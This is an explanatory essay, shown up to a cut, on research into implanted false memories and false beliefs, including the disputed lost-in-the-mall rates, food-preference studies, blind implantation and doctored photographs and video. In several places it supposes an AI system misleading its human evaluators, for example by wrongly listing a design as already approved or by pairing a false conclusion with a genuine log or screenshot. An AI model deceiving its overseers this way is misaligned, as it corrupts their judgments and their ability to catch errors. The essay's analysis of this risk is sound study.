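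But someone could meet all six requirements without remembering anything. A student who believes the interviewer and tries to picture the scene over three interviews can easily produce ten details, and will truthfully say they believed it had happened. The first requirement treats reporting details as a sign of remembering, and the last tests for false belief.

Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek obtained the transcripts and had two trained judges recode them. Using Shaw and Porter's definition, the judges got 70% again. They then applied two older schemes that separate remembering from believing. Under a scheme from an earlier study about slime in a teacher's desk, 30% of the crime group had a false memory and another 43% had only images. Under the scheme from the mega-analysis, 26% had a false memory and 43% accepted the event without remembering it. The two groups add up to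 about 70% under either scheme because Shaw and Porter had also counted people who believed in the event without remembering it.

The lower figures also depend on how the two judges settled their disagreements. They agreed on 80% of the transcripts and settled most of the rest in the stricter direction. If they had settled every disagreement in the more lenient direction, the rates would have been 33% on the mega-analysis scheme and 43% on the other. The group had 30 people, so reclassifying four of them changes a rate by 13 percentage points.

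Wade, Garry and Pezdek then tested whether the definitions matched ordinary people's understanding of remembering. They showed more than 300 online workers transcripts that Shaw and Porter had counted as false memories, and asked how confident they were, from 0 to 100, that the participant was remembering the event. The workers generally doubted that participants were remembering in the transcripts that the judges had moved to the images-only group, with average ratings of 17 and 22 in two experiments. Transcripts that the judges also counted as memories averaged 66 and 52.

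Shaw defended the original scheme by arguing that researchers who study false confessions put false beliefs and false memories in one category, since either can lead an innocent person to confess sincerely. She also pointed out that memory researchers often say observers can't tell true memories from false ones, yet use observers to decide who has a false memory. Only the participants know whether they feel they are remembering, so she wanted their own reports to play a larger part. She granted that coding beliefs and memories separately as well would have been useful.

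Brewin and Andrews raised another possibility, that some of the crimes may have happened. In a large British survey, almost half of 11- to 17-year-olds reported committing at least one criminal act, and Shaw and Porter's printed examples were minor scuffles and fights. This argument is less persuasive because the suggested crime in the study had involved the police, and a parent would probably remember a police visit.

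Wade and Garry are among the researchers who defend a rate of about a third. They argued that the 70% rate was too high because coders had mistaken belief and imagination for memory, and Brewin and Andrews make much the same argument against the rate of a third.

### The Irish transcripts, detail by detail

Murphy and colleagues made their transcripts public after repeating the mall study, and in December 2024 Andrews and Brewin published a reanalysis of them. They concentrated on the 43 people, out of 123, whom the Irish coders had judged to have a full or partial false memory. In an article for a general audience, Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, they explain how they began by breaking the invented story into six core details:

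- the participant was about five years old
- they were lost for an extended time
- they cried
- an older woman found them
- they got back to their family
- it happened in the particular shopping centre that the story named

They then looked for each detail in each transcript. According to Drouin and colleagues, a participant could recall a detail explicitly, recall a different version, be uncertain, say they didn't recall it, or not mention it. For example, a participant who said that it must have been the mother who found them would be recalling a different version of the fourth detail.

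| | Full false memory (10 people) | Partial false memory (33 people) | All 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of core details explicitly recalled, out of six | 2.70 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Did not explicitly recall being lost | 20% | 60% | about half |
| Explicitly recalled none of the six | none | 39% | 30% |
| Described a possibly real event of a similar kind | 50% | 52% | about half |

Nobody recalled more than four of the six details. The second row weakens the original count most, because it is hard to see how someone who doesn't recall getting lost can have a memory of it. The Irish coding scheme allowed this because any remembered element, however minor, counted as a partial memory.

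The last row covers people who described getting lost somewhere else, getting lost more than once, being abandoned rather than lost, or something similar. One participant said they didn't really remember the suggested event, "But me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence". Another told the interviewer, "My memory is completely different than the other [suggested] memory." Andrews and Brewin say all of these participants clearly distinguished the real event from the suggested one. If so, the coders sometimes recorded a false memory for someone who was explaining why the suggested story didn't match what they remembered.

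Of all 123 participants, 31% described such an experience. The share was half among the 43 whom coders judged to have a false memory and about a fifth among the other 80. Andrews and Brewin see this as evidence that real events had inflated the count of false memories. But talking about a related experience may instead help a false memory form. In Hyman's experiments, students who talked about related things they knew were more likely to develop one. Both explanations predict the same difference between the groups, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

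Finally, Andrews and Brewin excluded cases step by step. They removed people who may have been describing a real event, required a minimum of core details, and considered whether participants themselves said they remembered. This left five of the 123 people, or 4%.

The 4% is probably a little low even on their own terms. The study was supposed to include only people who had never been lost in a shop. If the 38 or so participants with possibly real experiences are removed from the count, they should be removed from the total too, which leaves five out of 85, or about 6%. Both rates are based on only five people, so one or two more or fewer would change them noticeably.

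### The replies of 2025

Wade, Loftus and three co-authors replied in *Still Lost in the Mall*, and Murphy and Greene replied separately. Both groups expect false memories to contain some truth. Drouin and colleagues set out their more specific objections.

Wade and her co-authors note that true memories also lose and change details. They cite work in which about 80% of the details in people's true childhood memories did not match photographs of the events. If a person can remember a real birthday party and get most of it wrong, then recalling only one or two details of the mall story doesn't prove that a participant has no memory of it. Judging whether 1.47 out of six core details is low would require the same count for the participants' real events. If a participant recalled only two of six core details of a real trip to the beach, and everyone agreed that they remembered the trip, Andrews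 and Brewin's case would be considerably weaker.

Murphy and Greene think the six details were badly chosen. For instance, none of the ten people with full memories mentioned being five years old, but people describing a childhood event don't usually state their age, especially to an interviewer who already knows it. Counting details also gives each one the same weight, so the name of the shopping centre matters as much as having been lost. It also leaves out how rich the account was, how clear the participant found the memory, and whether they believed it.

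These are fair criticisms of the average of 1.47, and dropping the age from the list would make the accounts look more complete. But they don't affect the finding that about half of the 43 people did not explicitly recall being lost, which is the one detail any reasonable list would have to include.

Both replies also repeat that other things matter more than the exact rate. Murphy and Greene write that "there is no absolute false memory rate" and that even a rate of 4% would be important for theory and in court. Like Nash and colleagues, they predict that longer and heavier suggestion would have a stronger effect than the mild suggestion they used, but this prediction remains untested.

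Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, mostly side with Andrews and Brewin but find fault with both analyses. Researchers commonly want two coders to reach a kappa of at least 0.7 or 0.8, but the Irish coders reached only 0.60. In the reanalysis, kappa was 0.49 for the weakest item, even though looking for one detail at a time should be easier than judging a whole memory. Szojka and colleagues doubt that a second team would get the same results from either coding guide, and they criticize both groups for not pointing out the low agreement. With agreement this low, neither 35% nor 4% deserves much confidence as a precise figure.

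Those who hold this view also stress plausibility. Getting lost in a shop happens in many stories, so it is easy to imagine. Researchers have had much less success planting memories of unlikely events. When Pezdek's group suggested either getting lost in a mall or receiving an enema to 20 teenagers and young adults, 15% came to remember getting lost and none remembered an enema. A study of children found the same pattern. Szojka and colleagues conclude that we can infer little from the mall rates about false memories of sexual abuse, because the children they describe had no familiar story about abuse to draw on and had strong reasons to keep quiet about it.

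They add that real accusations pass through safeguards that the experiments lack. The mock jurors in the Irish study read an extract without any warning, whereas real jurors hear a defence lawyer attack the witness's account. Of 500 sampled reports of child sexual abuse in the United States, 17% reached court. These safeguards are a good reason not to treat laboratory rates as the share of false accusations, but a weaker reason to think that people rarely form false memories, since a memory can be false without ever reaching a courtroom.

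Andrews and Brewin restated their case in Scientific American in July 2025, after both replies had appeared, but did not address the objections to the six details. Drouin and colleagues, who reviewed the dispute that October, mention no further response. They treat the 4% and Shaw and Porter's 70% as two outliers in a large literature. They also doubt that dividing memories into full and partial is worthwhile, because researchers define full memories as the more detailed ones and then report their greater detail as a finding. Rating memories on a scale of strength would avoid this circularity.

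### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about words

Family members' recollections can't settle whether the participants had really been lost as children. Researchers can avoid this problem by suggesting something that people rarely do and that parents would be unlikely to forget. Seven of the studies in Brewin and Andrews's table used a balloon ride. Depending on the study and the condition, researchers judged that between 5% and 41% of participants remembered the ride, not counting those who reported only images. The average over the seven studies is about 19%. So real events that parents had forgotten can't account for most false memories in general, even if they account for many in the Irish study.

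Researchers can also ask participants whether they felt they were remembering. In the Irish study, 14% said yes. In the balloon experiment with 89 students, 20% did, and that figure is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on a coder's judgment or on an event that might well have happened. Participants may say they remember in order to please an interviewer. But a self-reported rate between a tenth and a fifth fits the evidence better than either 4% or a third, at least for a plausible event and two or three interviews.

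The remaining disagreements are about what counts as a false memory, and they can persist even when both sides agree on what a participant said. For example, a participant who once got lost in a supermarket and found their own way back might, after two interviews, remember a kind old lady being there. Wade and her co-authors would call this a false memory because the researchers introduced the old lady. Andrews and Brewin would class it as a possibly real event and leave it out of the count. The two sides also differ on how many details a memory needs and whether the person must trust it.

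The right definition depends on the purpose. Andrews and Brewin's definition suits a court that has to decide whether a confident witness could be describing an entirely invented event, and by that definition such cases are rare. Someone who wants to know how often suggestion changes what people say about their past should also count reports like the supermarket with the old lady in it. None of these definitions describes very well the mistake of a person who approves an AI system's false answer, because that person may have no memory of the matter.

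## Whether a false belief matters without a false memory

Many of the people whom the two camps count differently accepted that the suggested event happened but did not remember it. In the Irish study, they outnumbered the people who said they remembered the event by 52% to 14%. Brewin and Andrews, like Wade and Garry, leave them out of false memory rates, while Shaw would count them.

Remembering matters a great deal in court, where a witness has to describe what happened, but less when someone only has to act. A patient whose medical file lists a penicillin allergy will refuse the drug whether or not she remembers the rash, and an evaluator who reads that a program passed its tests may approve it without having seen any test run. If planted beliefs work in the same way, a count of false memories leaves out most of the people whose decisions a suggestion could change. Psychologists have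 mostly used food to test whether planted beliefs affect behavior.

### What people choose to eat

The food experiments usually take two sessions a week apart. Participants first rate how much they like several dozen foods and how likely it is that various things happened to them before the age of ten. At the second session, the researchers give them feedback that is supposedly based on their answers but includes one invented event. Some participants read that they once got sick from egg salad, others that they loved asparagus the first time they tried it. They then fill in most of the questionnaires again. No relative vouches for the event, and nobody presses participants to remember it over several interviews.

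Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015), in *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events*, pooled the raw data from eight such experiments with 1,369 participants, of whom 832 had received a suggestion and 537 had not. They left out anyone who had thought from the start that the event probably happened. After the suggestion, participants said whether they had a specific memory of the event, believed it happened but didn't remember it, or were sure it never happened. Bernstein and colleagues counted someone as believing or remembering only if that person's confidence that the event happened had also gone up.

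By this measure, 40% of the people who received a suggestion came to believe it and 7% remembered it. Among controls, 8% believed it and 2% remembered it, perhaps because some people answered carelessly or recalled something real.

The table gives average ratings after the suggestion, on scales from 1 to 8. When the suggestion was that a food had made someone sick, Bernstein and colleagues reversed the ratings for liking and willingness, so a higher number always means a shift in the suggested direction.

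| | Controls (537) | Did not believe (437) | Believed (336) | Remembered (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the event happened | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Liking for the food | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Willingness to eat it | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Bernstein and colleagues found that people who believed the suggestion and people who remembered the event both differed from the controls in liking and willingness, but not reliably from each other. In their statistical model, the small effect of the suggestion on liking disappeared once they accounted for how much each person's belief had changed. They conclude that belief in an event, not memory of it, changes preferences.

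The evidence that a false belief can change liking without a false memory is stronger than the evidence that a memory adds nothing. Only 59 people reported a memory, and their liking had shifted 0.6 points more on average than that of people who only believed. With a group that small, the analysis could well have missed an added effect of memory.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate here, because the researchers could randomly assign suggestions but not beliefs. Some of the experiments had not measured liking beforehand, so the pooled analysis uses only the later ratings, and someone who never cared for egg salad may find it easy to believe that it once made them ill. Existing tastes can't be the whole explanation. If the suggestion had merely sorted people by taste, the 832 who received one would have matched the controls on average, but their average rating was about 0.3 points further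 in the suggested direction. The shift is small partly because more than half of them didn't accept the suggestion.

The believers' average confidence was 4.0, below the midpoint of the scale, yet their preferences had shifted. Going from "definitely not" to "possibly" may be enough to change a practical decision. An evaluator can stop looking for the flaw in a piece of code without being convinced that the code is safe.

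The pooled analysis covers only what people said they would eat, but one of the eight experiments also recorded what they ate. Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, suggested to 120 students at Maastricht University that egg salad had made them ill as children, and used another 60 as controls. At the end of the second session they offered everyone sandwiches with five different fillings as thanks, and an experimenter who didn't know each student's group noted what they took. Four months later a different experimenter invited the students to a taste test, supposedly for another laboratory, and 153 came.

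Forty-one students came to believe the suggestion that egg salad had once made them ill, and only three of them said they remembered it happening. Just after the suggestion, both the believers and the nonbelievers ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the controls did. Four months later the believers were still eating fewer, while the nonbelievers had gone back to eating egg salad, though the difference between the two groups was modest. Geraerts and colleagues think that the mere thought of getting ill from egg salad put both groups off it for a while, and that only belief made the effect last.

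Disgust may be a special case. But evaluators often rate an answer within minutes of reading it, and at that point the students were still affected despite their disbelief.

### Telling people that they said so themselves

In an implantation study, the false information seems to come from a parent. *A New Method to Implant False Autobiographical Memories* (Otgaar, Moldoveanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced blind implantation, in which the information seems to come from the participant. The idea came from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has altered their earlier choices.

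Participants read a list of 20 childhood events online and mark the ones that happened to them. One of the 20 is the critical event, such as losing a swimming costume while swimming, and only people who say it never happened to them continue. A week later they receive a list of five events and are told they had reported experiencing all of them. Four come from their own answers, and the fifth is the critical event. Participants rate from 1 to 8 how strongly they believe each event happened and how well they remember it. They then imagine the event, including where it took place and who was there, rate it again, and write down any details.

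Nobody has to question parents, train interviewers or code transcripts, so the arguments over the Irish coders don't arise. But participants forget things, as parents do. One student in the 2022 study wrote about a trip to some salt lakes with a friend and a teacher, and about catching a pair of slipping briefs just in time. That may well have happened, and the student could have answered no the first time because the briefs never quite came off.

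Other researchers soon adopted the method. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) used it in *Trained but still tricked* to test a training against false memories with 294 people, mostly Belgian students. The training didn't help. *A Cross‐Cultural Examination of False Beliefs and False Memories* (2026) covers 184 people from Western countries and Indonesia. The table gives the rates after the imagination exercise, and no one appears in both columns.

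| Invented event | Participants | False belief | False memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a swimming costume while swimming | 99 | 24% | 11% |
| Swimming trunks falling off, or breaking something valuable in a shop | 294 | 15% | 3.4% |
| An altercation with torn clothing | 184 | 24.5% | 6.5% |

In *Examining the effects of mood and emotional valence*, Shahvaroughi, Dyevre and Otgaar (2025) found rates from 6% to 34% among 242 adults aged up to 81. Negative events produced more belief than positive ones, whereas in the food studies people accepted "you loved it" more readily than "you got sick". Those two suggestions also differed in how specific they were, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

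False beliefs are two to four times as common as false memories in the table, but the scoring rule exaggerates the gap. Participants have a false belief if they rate their belief at 5 or more and their memory lower than their belief. They have a false memory only if they rate their memory at 5 or more and their belief exactly the same, so someone who gives 8 for belief and 7 for memory counts as having only a false belief. When Bücken and colleagues applied the rule to real events that participants had reported, it classed only 32% to 47% of participants as remembering each event, and most of the others as believing it had happened. A false memory rate of 3.4% therefore looks less negligible than it would if the rule classed nearly everyone as remembering real events.

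In the same study, people who were less sure in the first session that the event had never happened were more likely to describe it later. Uncertainty may make people more open to suggestion, or the event may have happened to some of them.

Most people have good reason to trust a record of their own answers, so accepting one isn't especially gullible. An evaluator who works with an AI system over a long session could be in a similar position if the system's summary of the conversation lists a design as one the evaluator has already approved. The evaluator can usually scroll back and check, which the participants could not do. Bücken and colleagues propose that a suggestion may be harder to reject when it seems to come from oneself, but nobody has yet directly compared such a suggestion with one that seems to come from a parent.

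### How much plausibility limits belief

Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency on the Implantation*, used the blind method to test whether people resist suggestions of unlikely events. They screened 855 people and tested 103 of them. The likely event was losing a toy and the unlikely one was almost drowning in the ocean. Some participants read that they had reported the event happening once, and others read that they had reported it happening repeatedly.

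*Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when researchers suggested an event had happened once, up to 52% of participants believed they had lost a toy and 10% believed they had nearly drowned. When the researchers suggested it had happened repeatedly, the figures were 38.5% and 22.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Between 9% and 16% of participants had a false memory, depending on the group.

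The groups had only 22 to 30 people, so the 9.1% is two participants and the 52% is thirteen. The 52% also needs some caution because nearly every child loses a toy at some point. Some of those thirteen had probably just forgotten losing one, so the belief they formed from the false record was true.

The effect of frequency is less settled. In the 2022 study, before participants imagined the event, 37.5% believed they had lost a swimming costume once and 17% believed they had lost one repeatedly. Perhaps people told that they lost one many times doubt it because they remember none of those times. The study with Indonesian participants found no effect of frequency.

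The best-known evidence that plausibility matters comes from *Planting False Childhood Memories* (Pezdek, Finger and Hodge, 1997). The researchers read descriptions of three true and two false events to 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish high school students. One false event was a Catholic ritual and the other a Jewish one. Seven Catholics and no Jews remembered only the Catholic ritual, while three Jews and one Catholic remembered only the Jewish ritual. Two students remembered both. People seem to accept a false event more easily when they know how such an event normally goes.

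In their other experiment, three of 20 people remembered getting lost in a mall and none remembered an enema. This 0% is weak evidence that implausible events can't be planted, though people often cite it as showing that. If the two events had been equally easy to plant, all three memories would have been of the same event one time in four. And if the true rate for the enema were 10%, a sample of 20 people would include no cases about one time in eight.

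Later work suggests that plausibility affects false belief mainly at the very bottom of the scale. Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues (2012), in *Implausibility inhibits but does not eliminate false autobiographical beliefs*, had participants rate how plausible certain childhood events were for them, and later suggested that an unlikely one had happened. People who had given the lowest possible rating were the least likely to believe it. The risk was much higher, and about the same, at every rating above that. Even among people who had found the event highly implausible, a minority came to believe in it more and rated it much more plausible than before.

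Researchers can also raise plausibility on purpose. Mazzoni and colleagues chose an event few people would think likely, witnessing a demonic possession, and had participants read accounts of it happening to others. The accounts and a personal suggestion together made the event seem more plausible, and participants rated it as more likely to have happened to them. In later experiments, the accounts alone raised the likelihood ratings, provided they had a contemporary setting. Plausibility and likelihood ratings were uncorrelated, which fits the idea of a plausibility threshold fairly well but is puzzling if more plausibility always means more belief.

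This weakens the argument that false memories of sexual abuse must be rare because abuse is implausible. Scoboria and colleagues cite a survey in which a sizeable minority of American undergraduates thought it plausible that they had been abused and had forgotten it. Implausibility is also unlikely to protect evaluators much, because most of the false statements they have to catch concern ordinary things like the cost of a repair or the result of a test, and few people would rate such a statement at the very bottom of a plausibility scale.

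### Whether participants were only going along

Nearly all these rates come from what participants said or wrote, and some participants may have said what they thought the experimenter wanted. A student who reads that egg salad once made her ill, and then has to rate egg salad, could easily guess what the researchers hope to see.

Geraerts and colleagues did the most to rule out the possibility that students were just trying to please the experimenter. They made the sandwiches look like a thank-you and the taste test look like someone else's research. Afterward, they asked the students what they thought the study was about. Five said memory, none said false memory, and all of them thought the sessions were unrelated. It's hard to see why a student would avoid egg salad to please an experimenter from four months earlier.

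Blind implantation studies check more directly whether participants believe the false event. At the end, the researchers reveal that one of the five events is false and ask which. Someone who had only been playing along should identify it immediately. In the 2022 study, 77% of all participants identified it, but of the 25 with a false belief, 13 did and 12 picked a real event. So 12 of 99 people kept their false belief after being told that one event was false, about half the original rate. Even this number is a little uncertain, since someone with no firm opinion who guessed would also pick a real event four times out of five.

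Bernstein, Scoboria and colleagues (2017), in *“False Memory” is a linguistic convenience*, gave 360 students a misinformation task and a word-list task in which people tend to recall "sleep" after studying words like "bed" and "tired". Most of the students also received a false suggestion about spoiled peach yogurt. Susceptibility to this suggestion was only weakly related to susceptibility to misinformation, and its relation to the word-list errors was weak and inconsistent. If participants were simply agreeable, these relations should have been stronger, so the results count against a general tendency to comply, although unreliable measures would also produce weak correlations. The weak correlations also mean that a company couldn't use one such test to screen out suggestible evaluators.

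The difference between sincerely believing a false claim and going along with it is crucial for a witness but matters less for training an AI system, because a rating given out of politeness or fatigue counts as much as a sincere one. Compliance could contribute less to evaluators' errors than to the laboratory rates, because evaluators have no experimenter to please and may have instructions to look for mistakes. It could contribute more if they are reluctant to contradict a system that is usually right.

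## How much doctored photographs and video add

Almost all the suggestions described so far were spoken or written. Many people would expect a fabricated picture to be more persuasive. People treat photographs as records, and they can dismiss a relative's story about a balloon ride more easily than a picture of themselves in the basket. If pictures are more persuasive, experiments with written stories understate what an AI system that can generate images and video could lead people to believe.

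There is also reason to expect the opposite, because any one of the many details in a picture can give it away. Wade, Garry and Read (2002) pointed out in *A picture is worth a thousand lies* that a participant might recognize the old snapshot the researchers had cut up to make the fake, and that people increasingly know how easy it is to alter a photograph.

### The balloon ride and the Viking ship

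Kimberley Wade and her co-authors ran what they believed was the first test of how doctored photographs affect memory. Twenty students in Wellington, New Zealand, took part. A relative of each student secretly supplied photographs of the student between the ages of four and eight and confirmed that the student had never been in a hot-air balloon. The researchers pasted the child and at least one family member into a picture of a balloon, then showed it to the student with three real childhood photographs and no written story.

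Each student had three interviews over one to two weeks. When a student couldn't remember anything, the interviewer said that this was common, asked them to close their eyes and picture being back in the balloon, and prompted them to think about the weather, who was there, and what they saw over the side. Students took copies of the photographs home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember.

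None of the 20 students reported a memory of the ride when they first saw the fake picture. By the end of the first interview, after the imagery exercise, 7 (35%) had a partial or clear memory of it, and by the third interview 10 (50%) did. One of them, who began with "no memory whatsoever", described at the last interview paying about $10 to go up about 20 metres, probably on a Saturday, while their mother took a photograph from the ground.

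The 50% rate is higher than the usual third, but six of the ten had only partial memories. Those six were on average 25% confident that the ride had happened. The four with clear memories averaged 67%, and students averaged 91% for the real events they recalled. Counting only the clear memories, the rate is 20%, about what researchers get from written stories.

Fewer than 30% of the students' statements about the ride described anything visible in the photograph. The rest concerned things like where the ride took place and how it felt, which the students had imagined or borrowed from real events. Wade and colleagues suggest that the photograph served mainly as proof that the ride had happened. Several students said it must have happened because there was a photograph, then tried to work out when and where.

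In *Doctored photographs create false memories of spectacular childhood events* (2023), Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment in Norway with a fake ride on a Viking ship. According to Drouin and colleagues, 4 of the 20 students had a false memory at the first interview and 8 (40%) at the third. Six of the eight memories were clear, compared with four of ten in New Zealand. With 20 people in each study, 50% and 40% differ by only two students, so the Norwegian result supports the original reasonably well. But the New Zealand study had no group that received the same suggestion in words, so its 50% doesn't measure how much the picture added.

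### Forty-five words against a picture

In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Wade gave 44 young adults either a doctored photograph of the balloon ride or a 45-word description of it. The description included the child's age, who went along, and an explanation that the balloon stayed near the ground because its ropes were still attached. In the figures that Brewin and Andrews collected, 82% of the people who read the description reported false images or memories of the ride, compared with 50% of those who saw the photograph. Without the people who had images but didn't take them for memories, the rates were about 41% and 29%.

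On that stricter count, the difference is about three people. The participants' own ratings hardly differed, averaging 1.6 for the description and 1.4 for the photograph on a scale from 1 (did not remember the ride at all) to 7. The description seems to have led people to picture the ride and talk about it more, without making many more of them feel they remembered it.

The usual explanation is that a picture constrains the imagination. Someone who reads that they once went up in a balloon with their father can imagine the field, the weather and their father's jacket for themselves, and the scene feels familiar because they will probably use things they know. A photograph fixes these details, often including some that match nothing in the person's memory. Garry and Wade also suggested that a short description is easier to process than an unfamiliar picture, and that people mistake this ease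 for familiarity.

In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues tested a related idea by giving 53 people both the description and the photograph, a few days apart, in random order. They saw two plausible outcomes. If people give the most weight to what they learn first, those who began with the description should form more false memories. But those people would also have imagined their own balloon before seeing the one in the photograph, and if the two didn't match, they might become suspicious and reject the whole event.

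The description-first group formed more false memories. By the last interview, about 67% of them reported images or memories of the ride, against 41% of the photograph-first group. They also believed more strongly that the ride had happened, as rated by two judges on a scale from 1 to 5. Even among people with no images or memories, the average rating was 3.4 in the description-first group and 2.5 in the photograph-first group. So seeing the photograph afterward did not undo the effect of the description, even though it may have contradicted what people had imagined.

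This experiment also weakens the 2005 result. At the first interview, when each group had seen only one kind of evidence, the description had no advantage over the picture. Wade and colleagues think this may be because the earlier description named the participant's home town and the new one did not. If so, whether words do better than a picture may depend on how well they fit the person, and a writer who knows a lot about the reader would have an advantage.

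The mega-analysis by Scoboria and colleagues also found a lower rate of false memories with photographs, at 25.9% of the 170 people who saw a photograph of the event and 33.6% of the 253 who did not. This is little reason to think that the photographs lowered the rate, because a smaller share of the people who saw one were told to imagine the event. The largest of the four photograph studies, by Strange, Wade and Hayne, contributed 100 of the 170 people and did not instruct them to imagine it. Only 58 of the 253 people without a photograph lacked such instructions. False memories were about twice as common with the instructions as without them, so this difference alone would lead us to expect rates of about 26% with a photograph and 33% without, almost exactly those found. The calculation is rough, because the same 100 people also make up most of those who had no such instructions. The comparison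 is also limited because every photograph showed the same balloon ride.

Strange and her co-authors also varied the age at which the ride had supposedly happened. Of the people who believed they were seeing themselves at age two, 38% reported images or memories, compared with 19% of those who believed they were seeing themselves at ten. Most people expect to remember nothing from age two, so having no memory of the ride gave the first group no reason to doubt it.

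Participants in these studies had to promise not to talk to their families, but Wade and Laney (2008), in *Time to rewrite your autobiography?*, describe an experiment in which pairs of adult siblings tried separately to recall a balloon ride that never happened and then discussed it online. Almost a quarter reported false memories, but the rate fell sharply after the discussion. Wade and Laney suggest that a sceptical sibling may have pressed the other to think about where the memory came from.

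### Real photographs next to false claims

The highest rate in the implantation studies that Scoboria and colleagues reviewed came from an experiment that used genuine photographs. Some psychotherapists were advising clients who suspected forgotten childhood abuse to look through family albums. In *True Photographs and False Memories*, Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004) examined whether this was risky. They asked 45 students to remember two real school events and an invented prank, later reused by other researchers, in which the student and a friend put slime in the teacher's desk. All the students heard the story, which was set in first or second grade. Half also received their class photograph from that year, which showed the teacher and classmates but not the prank.

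Over the next week, the students tried to remember the prank every day, and the interviewer phoned them once to encourage them. At the second interview, judges who didn't know who had received a photograph found memories of the prank in 65% of the students who had one and 23% of the others. The table compares these rates with the approximate figures from the two balloon experiments.

| What the researchers compared | Participants | Memories only | Memories or images |
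|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored photograph of the event, or a written description | 44 | Photograph 29%, description 41% | Photograph 50%, description 82% |
| Doctored photograph first, or description first | 53 | Photograph 10%, description 23% | Photograph 41%, description 67% |
| Story with a real class photograph, or story alone | 45 | With photograph 65%, alone 23% | With photograph 78%, alone 46% |

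The students judged to have false memories of the prank rated them about as highly as their memories of the real events, both for how much they seemed to relive the event and for how sure they were that it had happened. They were probably not just being polite. When one student learned that the prank was invented, she or he said, "No way! I remember it! That is so weird!" When told that one event was false, all but three students picked the prank, but they had spent a week working on that event and could easily have guessed.

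Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the photograph may have made the story seem more authoritative, although it didn't show the prank. Students could also look along the rows and wonder which friend had helped them, and a face they remembered from the photograph could blend with the imagined scene and make it more vivid. The researchers checked whether the photograph had simply led students to spend more time on the task, but both groups reported working on it about six times.

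Speculation and blending fit the constraint account well. The class photograph supplied true, familiar details and left the event to the imagination, whereas the balloon photograph fixed how the event looked. But the studies used different events and combined pictures with words in different ways, and none of them compared a picture of the event, a picture of its setting and no picture for the same event. The 65% estimate comes from 23 people and has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. Lindsay and colleagues warn that the effect may not carry over to other childhood events.

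Strange, Garry and colleagues showed people news headlines about world events, some of them false, and put loosely related photographs next to half of the headlines. People were more likely to say they remembered a false event when a photograph accompanied it, and they said so immediately after seeing the headline once.

The class photograph was genuine, so a forensic tool would have found no tampering. An AI system's report can likewise place a false conclusion next to a genuine screenshot, log file or quotation that is related to the subject but doesn't support it. A human evaluator who checks only whether the item is authentic will miss the false conclusion.

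### Fabricated evidence about what a person did

People expect to have forgotten most childhood events. Other researchers have tried to convince people of something false about what they had done in the last few hours or minutes.

In 1996, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type letters on a computer as another person read them out, and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash it. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused each student of pressing the key, though none had. Overall, 69% signed a confession, 28% came to believe they had done it, and 9% made up details of how it had happened.

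Kassin and Kiechel also varied the pace of the typing and whether the person reading out the letters, who worked for the researchers, claimed to have seen the student hit the key. At the slow pace with no witness, 35% signed and nobody came to believe they had hit the key. At the fast pace with a witness, everyone signed and 65% believed they had hit it. The false evidence was a single spoken claim, with no picture or document, but the students had been typing too fast to be sure which keys they had hit.

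Robert Nash and Wade used doctored video instead of a witness, in a procedure that Wade and Laney describe. Students answered general-knowledge questions on a computer and bet fake money on their answers. A green tick meant they should take money from the "bank", and a red cross meant they should return some. Two hours later, the experimenter accused them of taking money when they should have returned it, and said they would lose their payment for taking part. Half of the students heard that a video proved it. The other half watched the video, in which the researchers had replaced a green tick with a red cross.

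Almost everyone who watched the doctored video confessed. More than 70% also told someone else, who was secretly working with the researchers, that they had made the mistake. They had no obvious reason to lie to that person, so many of them probably believed it. The students who only heard about a video resisted the accusation more and were less likely to come to believe it.

The student in the doctored video really had taken the money, and the researchers had changed only the symbol on the screen. Two hours later, few people could remember which symbol had appeared before each of many similar moves.

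Wade, Green and Nash (2010) then tested whether doctored video could lead people to accuse someone else. Sixty students did the gambling task next to another person. The researchers later claimed that this person had cheated and asked the students to sign a statement saying they had witnessed it. About 40% of the students who saw a doctored video of the cheating signed at the first request, compared with about 10% of those who heard that a video existed but didn't see it, and about 5% of those who heard only the accusation.

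These two experiments are the best evidence that seeing a fabricated record has more effect than hearing about it. But they compared seeing the video only with being told that a video existed. Nobody read a detailed description of the video, whereas participants in Garry and Wade's experiment read one of the balloon ride. The students who signed also may not have remembered anything. They could have concluded from the video that the other person had cheated and that they must have seen it.

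### Fabricated news photographs

In 2013, Frenda and colleagues published by far the largest experiment with doctored photographs. More than 5,000 readers of the online magazine Slate saw photographs of three real political events and one invented one. One fake showed President Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran, and another showed President Bush on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina. About half the readers said they remembered the invented event, and more than a quarter said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember the handshake and less likely to remember the holiday.

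Every reader saw a photograph, so the experiment can't show how much the photographs added. Some readers probably also believed the magazine because it was reputable, and answered accordingly. The political difference is harder to explain this way, because conservatives and liberals saw the same pictures in the same magazine. It suggests that people accept fabricated evidence more readily when it confirms what they already think, much as participants accept childhood events more readily when they find them plausible.

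### Edited images and generated video

Wade and her co-authors made each balloon picture by hand. Software can now do this in seconds, and phones remove people from photographs and merge several shots into one, sometimes without the owner noticing. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Elizabeth Loftus, tested how AI-edited pictures affect people's memory of the originals.

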